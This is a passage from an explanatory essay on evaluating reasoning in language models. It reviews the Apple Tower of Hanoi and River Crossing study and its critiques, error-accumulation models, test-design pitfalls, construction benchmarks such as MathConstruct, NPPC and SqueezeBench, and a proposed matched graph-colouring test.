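Shojaee and colleagues also put a solution algorithm in the prompt for two of the puzzles, and the models did no better. The researchers concluded that the models have trouble carrying out prescribed steps. That conclusion is fair for the Tower of Hanoi, because the algorithm determines every move. But for Checker Jumping, the prompt contained a general backtracking search that tries each legal move until one sequence works, so a model that follows it still has to do the whole search.

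### Which objections hold

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment drafted largely by Claude Opus, objects that some answers could not fit within the output limit. It estimates that each Tower of Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, so twelve discs need about 41,000 tokens and thirteen need 82,000, which is over the limit. Failures at thirteen discs or more are therefore not evidence about reasoning, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those sizes from a revised version. But eight discs need only about 2,550 tokens, so the limit cannot explain the collapse, as Lawsen acknowledges.

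Lawsen suggests instead that models choose to stop early. Some evidence supports this. A replication quoted in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)* found that above about seven discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stated the algorithm and wrote out an answer without working through the moves. When the software engineer Sean Goedecke gave R1 a ten-disc puzzle, it soon wrote in its trace that "generating all those moves manually is impossible". Stopping early helps explain why the traces got shorter, but it doesn't explain the illegal moves, which typically appeared after about 40 or 50 of the 255 moves with eight discs.

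The objection to River Crossing is correct. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the original study scored every answer to those puzzles as a failure. Because the test accepted only solutions, a model could get no credit for recognising that none existed. The revised version stops at five pairs. The failures at three pairs still count, because that puzzle has a solution.

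Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, and they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. He ran only a few trials, and the program is a textbook exercise that a model could recall. The result shows that the models know the procedure, but not that they can carry it out themselves, move by move. Shojaee and colleagues reply that allowing code would be like letting a student use software in an exam on integration. Forbidding code is a reasonable way to test execution, but failing that test is a poor basis for saying that a model does not understand the puzzle.

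Another suggestion was that long answers fail because models pick each token partly at random. With this randomness, R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disc puzzles and collapsed at nine discs, but when Shojaee and colleagues removed it, R1 collapsed at eight. Random choice is therefore not the cause, although a model can still make execution errors without it because its most probable token may be wrong.

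### What later tests found

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, with each request starting from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently with about eight or more discs. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving discs back and forth legally without making progress. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), which used at most eight discs to avoid the token limit, reports a similar threshold of seven or eight for Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1.

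On River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, Gemini did far better than the models in the Apple study. It solved the three-pair puzzle without much trouble and succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. It did worst with only five pairs and a boat that holds three.

The large puzzle is easy because it has a simple routine. One pair stays with the boat and ferries the others over, one pair at a time, which takes 197 crossings. Every actor is always with their own agent, so the routine never breaks the rules. With five pairs and three places in the boat, there is no such routine, and very few sequences work. Gemini's success with 100 pairs is therefore good evidence that it can find or recall a rule and apply it many times, but not that it can search for a solution.

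Smaller steps did help once the prompt included a strategy, whereas the prompts for Gemini were close to Apple's original ones, which gave only the rules. The system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) completed the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. It made separate model calls for each move and chose the move by vote.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried the same approach on Checker Jumping and found that voting was not enough. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 discs, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on any move, so voting reliably picked the right one. Most moves in Checker Jumping were just as easy, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time, and voting only confirmed the error. Which moves were hard varied from model to model, so the difficulty did not depend on the puzzle alone.

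Pushkin and Abbé then had the model predict eight moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed, and combined predictions that started from neighbouring positions. On the puzzle with 13 checkers of each colour, which takes 195 moves, o4-mini's success rate rose from zero to 76%. GPT-5.2's rose from zero to 80% with 17 of each colour, which takes 323 moves. The models could already find the right moves, but not reliably when they were given only one position at a time.

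### Competing explanations of a failed construction

If models lack general reasoning, their success should depend on how familiar a puzzle is, not on the number or difficulty of its steps. Claude's results on the two short puzzles fit this prediction, and Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing examples may be rare in the training data. GPT-4's trouble with renamed Blocksworld plans also fits. The evidence would be clearer if a model could not make even single moves in an unfamiliar puzzle after reading a complete strategy for it. The step-by-step results count against this explanation for the Tower of Hanoi.

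A narrower claim is that models reason about each step but plan badly. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) reports that agents which chose one step at a time made short-sighted choices early and rarely recovered, even in fully predictable settings. When agents explicitly looked ahead, they stayed on a correct path for longer and recovered much more often. This improvement is hard to reconcile with a complete lack of reasoning, since the same models did better when a different procedure used their judgements.

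If models fail because they have too little computation, failures should cluster at the token limit, and a larger token budget should raise the score. Claude Fable 5.1 often ran out of tokens at high effort in the Endless Exam, but in the Apple study most failed attempts ended well below the limit. A model can also fail because it uses too little of its budget, and a larger budget would not fix that.

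*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues that researchers have mistaken unreliable execution for a failure to reason or plan. If execution is the problem, accuracy should fall as tasks get longer, even when the prompt determines every step, and the accumulation of small errors should explain the fall. Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested this in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, using about 200,000 prompts on eight repetitive tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and R1. For the Tower of Hanoi, they labelled the discs in random order to rule out memorised answers and gave the models a rule for which disc to move at each step. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew.

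Their explanation concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model picks out the relevant earlier tokens. They assume that it is always slightly off, that the errors add up over a long text, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. The resulting formula has two adjustable numbers: r, a noise rate, and q, roughly the number of ways to go wrong. When q is 2, the accuracy on a task of length c is

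1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

The table compares this with a fixed chance of error at every step. It uses r = 0.0001 and a fixed error rate that makes the two columns agree at 100 steps.

| Steps | Accuracy if errors build up | Accuracy with a fixed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |

Accumulating errors produce a long stretch of near-perfect scores and then a steep fall, much like the collapse in the Apple study. The formula fitted most of the results well but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. It worked there too once the prompt forced the model to use the same method for numbers of every length, which suggests that the model had been switching methods.

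Claude's results on the Tower of Hanoi also rule out a fixed error rate per move. If half of its eight-disc attempts had gone wrong by move 40, a fixed rate would let only about 1% reach move 255, which matches the collapse at eight discs. But at that rate, about four in ten of its five-disc attempts would also have failed, and it solved nearly all of those. The risk per move must have grown with the number of discs, either because errors built up or because Claude stopped working through the moves.

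The remaining possibility is that the task is so hard that people would also fail without paper or code. Researchers could test this by giving people the same instructions and checking whether they fail at similar sizes, but Shojaee and colleagues did not include human participants. A fair comparison would let people write but not erase, since a model can reread its trace but cannot change it. Difficulty is a weak explanation for failures on the eight-disc Tower of Hanoi, because a patient person with paper can apply a simple rule 255 times. It is a much stronger explanation for failures to find the shortest 28-mark Golomb ruler, which took a huge computer search to confirm.

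Unreliable execution is the best-supported explanation for the failures on the Tower of Hanoi. The cause is less clear for River Crossing with three pairs. Gemini's success shows that a reasoning model can solve it, but nobody has established why Claude could not.

### How test design changes the score

A checking score and a construction score start from different baselines, since guessing earns 50% on a balanced yes-or-no test but usually almost nothing on a construction test. One way to correct for this is to calculate

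(score − chance) / (1 − chance)

Correcting for guessing lowers a checking score of 60% to 20% but leaves a construction score of 40% unchanged. A model with these scores therefore seems better at checking only before the correction. The correction does not make the two tasks equally difficult.

A checking score also depends on how many errors the invalid objects contain. Suppose a model looks at each edge of a coloured graph with probability one half and accepts the colouring if it sees no clash. It accepts every valid colouring. If each invalid colouring has seven clashing edges, as the random colourings in GPT-4's test did on average, the model rejects 99% of them and scores almost perfectly. If each has only one, it rejects half, and its overall score falls to 75% on a test with equal numbers of valid and invalid colourings.

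Similarly, when a large share of the candidates in a construction test are valid, a model can succeed without searching. Test designers can tighten the conditions or, as in the Endless Exam, score the quality of a valid object. Size is an unreliable measure of difficulty, as Gemini's River Crossing results show, because a larger instance may have more solutions or a simpler rule.

#### Small instances can hide a coming drop

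If errors build up as in the table above, a model that scores 98% at 50 steps will score only 22% at 200, and a benchmark that stops at 50 steps will miss the drop. Such a benchmark would also miss the drop for the wandering searcher that skips one branch in a hundred. Two models can also look alike on short tasks and differ greatly on long ones. On a ten-step task, a model that gets 99% of steps right would score 90%, and one that gets 99.9% right would score 99%. But the first has an even chance of completing 69 steps, while the second has an even chance of completing 693.

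Lower scores on larger instances may partly reflect longer prompts rather than harder reasoning. *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) tested models on graphs with 10 to 10,000 vertices. Without code, Qwen2.5-72B's score fell from 31.7% to 0.5% across that range. But the prompt also grew from about 200 tokens to about 117,000, so the model may have failed to find the relevant edges before any difficult reasoning began.

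#### Format, budget and tools

The form of the answer can change which ability a test measures. In one olympiad problem, the task is to number the squares of an n × n grid so that as few paths as possible run uphill from a local low point. One benchmark accepts the formula for the smallest number of paths, 2n(n − 1) + 1. Another requires the filled grid, which is much harder to find. In the Tower of Hanoi, writing a program that generates the moves is easier than listing them, because a computer then carries out the steps.

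Wang and colleagues found that models using code came close to perfect scores on many classical graph tasks, since standard Python libraries already contain the algorithms. Such a score mainly shows that a model can recognise the problem and call the right function. That skill is often the one that matters in practical work, but the score provides little evidence of how the model would search in its own reasoning trace.

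Token limits affect both kinds of test, so scores are easier to interpret if researchers report answers that ran out of tokens separately from those that contained an error. Reporting the position of the first error also helps, because an answer that goes wrong at move 4 and one that goes wrong at move 250 both score zero.

### Three benchmarks for construction

MathConstruct tests whether a model can find the idea behind an olympiad construction. Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) read about 3,500 competition problems and kept 126 whose main difficulty is producing an object. One problem requires an n × n table with zeros on the diagonal, positive numbers elsewhere and rank 3, which means that every row is a sum of multiples of the same three rows. Putting (i − j)² in row i and column j works for every n, because it expands into three simple terms, i² − 2ij + j².

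A program checks each answer. The researchers also vary the numbers in the problems, giving 475 instances, and report a stricter score that counts a problem as solved only if the model solves every version. A model that had memorised a table for n = 10 would fail at n = 11, though one that had memorised a formula would not. They also use a coding agent to find problems that brute force could solve, and review those with very long answers.

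NPPC, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, tests how performance changes with problem size. It generates new instances of 25 NP-complete problems at any size, so a model cannot have memorised the answers and the test can always be made harder. Accuracy for leading models of early 2025 fell below 10% on large instances. That figure depends partly on the sizes the researchers chose, so the size at which a model starts to fail is more informative. Because every instance has a solution, the benchmark cannot test whether a model would notice when none exists.

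The researchers chose NP-complete problems partly because code should not make them trivial. This is true of the hardest large instances, but a model can solve many other instances by describing them to a solver, as the models in *Formalize, Don't Optimize* did.

*SqueezeBench* (Manrique, Xia and Szeider, 2026) contains ten problems for which nobody knows a general answer, including cap sets and Golomb rulers. For each problem, it records the best upper and lower limits proved so far, each as a formula or program that works for every size. To replace a limit, a model must prove in Lean that its new one is correct, never worse than the old one, and better for at least one size.

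The best possible limit would be the exact answer, which a program could in principle find by exhaustive search. To prevent such an unbeatable record, the checking software runs every new record at each size up to 100 within a fixed amount of computation, which rules out slow searches.

| | MathConstruct | NPPC | SqueezeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| What earns credit | A valid object | A witness | A proved improvement on a record |
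| Protection against memorisation | Changed numbers | New instances | No credit for matching the record |
| Protection against saturation | Difficult problems only | Larger instances | Each success raises the bar |
| Results | Best of 14 models: 54% | Below 10% on large instances | 142 accepted improvements |

The MathConstruct and NPPC results are from early 2025 and are weak evidence about current models. In the SqueezeBench results, from autumn 2026, agents based on Claude Opus 5 made 82 accepted improvements in 18.9 hours and beat all 20 starting records. Agents based on Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 then made 60 more improvements and beat 19 of the 20 records again. The two groups had different starting points, time limits and help, so the counts can't be used to rank the models.

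Most of this was catching up with published work, which the agents could look up. One result that may be new shows that a 100-vertex graph in which every edge belongs to exactly one triangle has at most 529 triangles. The best upper bound that Manrique and colleagues could derive from the literature was 566.

The Golomb ruler records show the difference between constructing an object and proving that no better one exists. For 28 marks, an agent took a ruler of length 585 from published tables, and Lean could easily check it. Exhaustive searches have shown that no shorter one exists, but they take far too long to repeat within the benchmark's limits. The best lower bound the agents proved was 536. For five marks, the length of the best ruler and the proven lower bound are both 11.

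### A matched test

None of these benchmarks compares recognition and construction on the same instances. A test that did so could use graph three-colouring at 10, 20, 40 and 80 vertices. At each size it would need 50 graphs that have a valid colouring and 50 that do not, all with the same number of vertices and edges so that a model could not tell the two groups apart by counting. A solver would determine the correct answers in advance.

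The model would do four tasks, each with and without code:

1. Checking: judge one valid colouring of each colourable graph, and one invalid colouring that differs at a single vertex and has exactly one clashing edge.
2. Deciding existence: say whether each of the 100 graphs has a valid colouring.
3. Constructing: colour each graph or report that no valid colouring exists, with a separate score for the 50 colourable graphs.
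4. Following a rule: go through the vertices in a given order and give each the lowest-numbered colour that no earlier neighbour has, using extra colours if necessary.

The last task is a control that uses the same graphs and answers of the same length but requires no choices, so it measures execution without search. Even at 80 vertices, an answer is only a list of 80 colours, which avoids the problem of long answers in Tower of Hanoi. A score near 50% is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way with 100 questions, and by about 14 with 50, so small differences between scores could be due to chance.

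| Scores without code as graphs grow | Scores with code | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Construction falls, checking and rule-following hold up | Construction recovers | The model cannot manage the search in its trace |
| Construction, checking and rule-following all fall | All recover | The model misreads edges or makes errors over long work |
| Construction falls, existence answers stay accurate | Construction recovers | The model judges existence from rough features of the graph |
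| Construction falls | Construction stays low | The model describes the problem wrongly, or its program searches badly |
| Checking falls, construction holds up | Checking recovers | The model has a good method for colouring but reports false clashes |

If a model answers existence questions accurately but fails at construction, researchers could investigate why by fixing the colours of a few vertices and asking it whether the rest of the graph can be coloured. Accurate answers would mean that the model could answer the questions that a search-to-decision reduction relies on, but failed to use those answers to construct a colouring. If accuracy dropped to chance, that would mean the earlier score came from a shortcut.

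Renaming the vertices and shuffling the edges would test whether the model relies on familiarity with the graph, since neither changes the problem. Doubling the token limit would show whether the model had run out of tokens. Giving the same graphs to people with pen and paper would show whether failing at 40 vertices is unusual. If construction scores stayed low even when the model could use code, running the solver for the same length of time would show whether the model's program was badly written or the graph was hard for any program.
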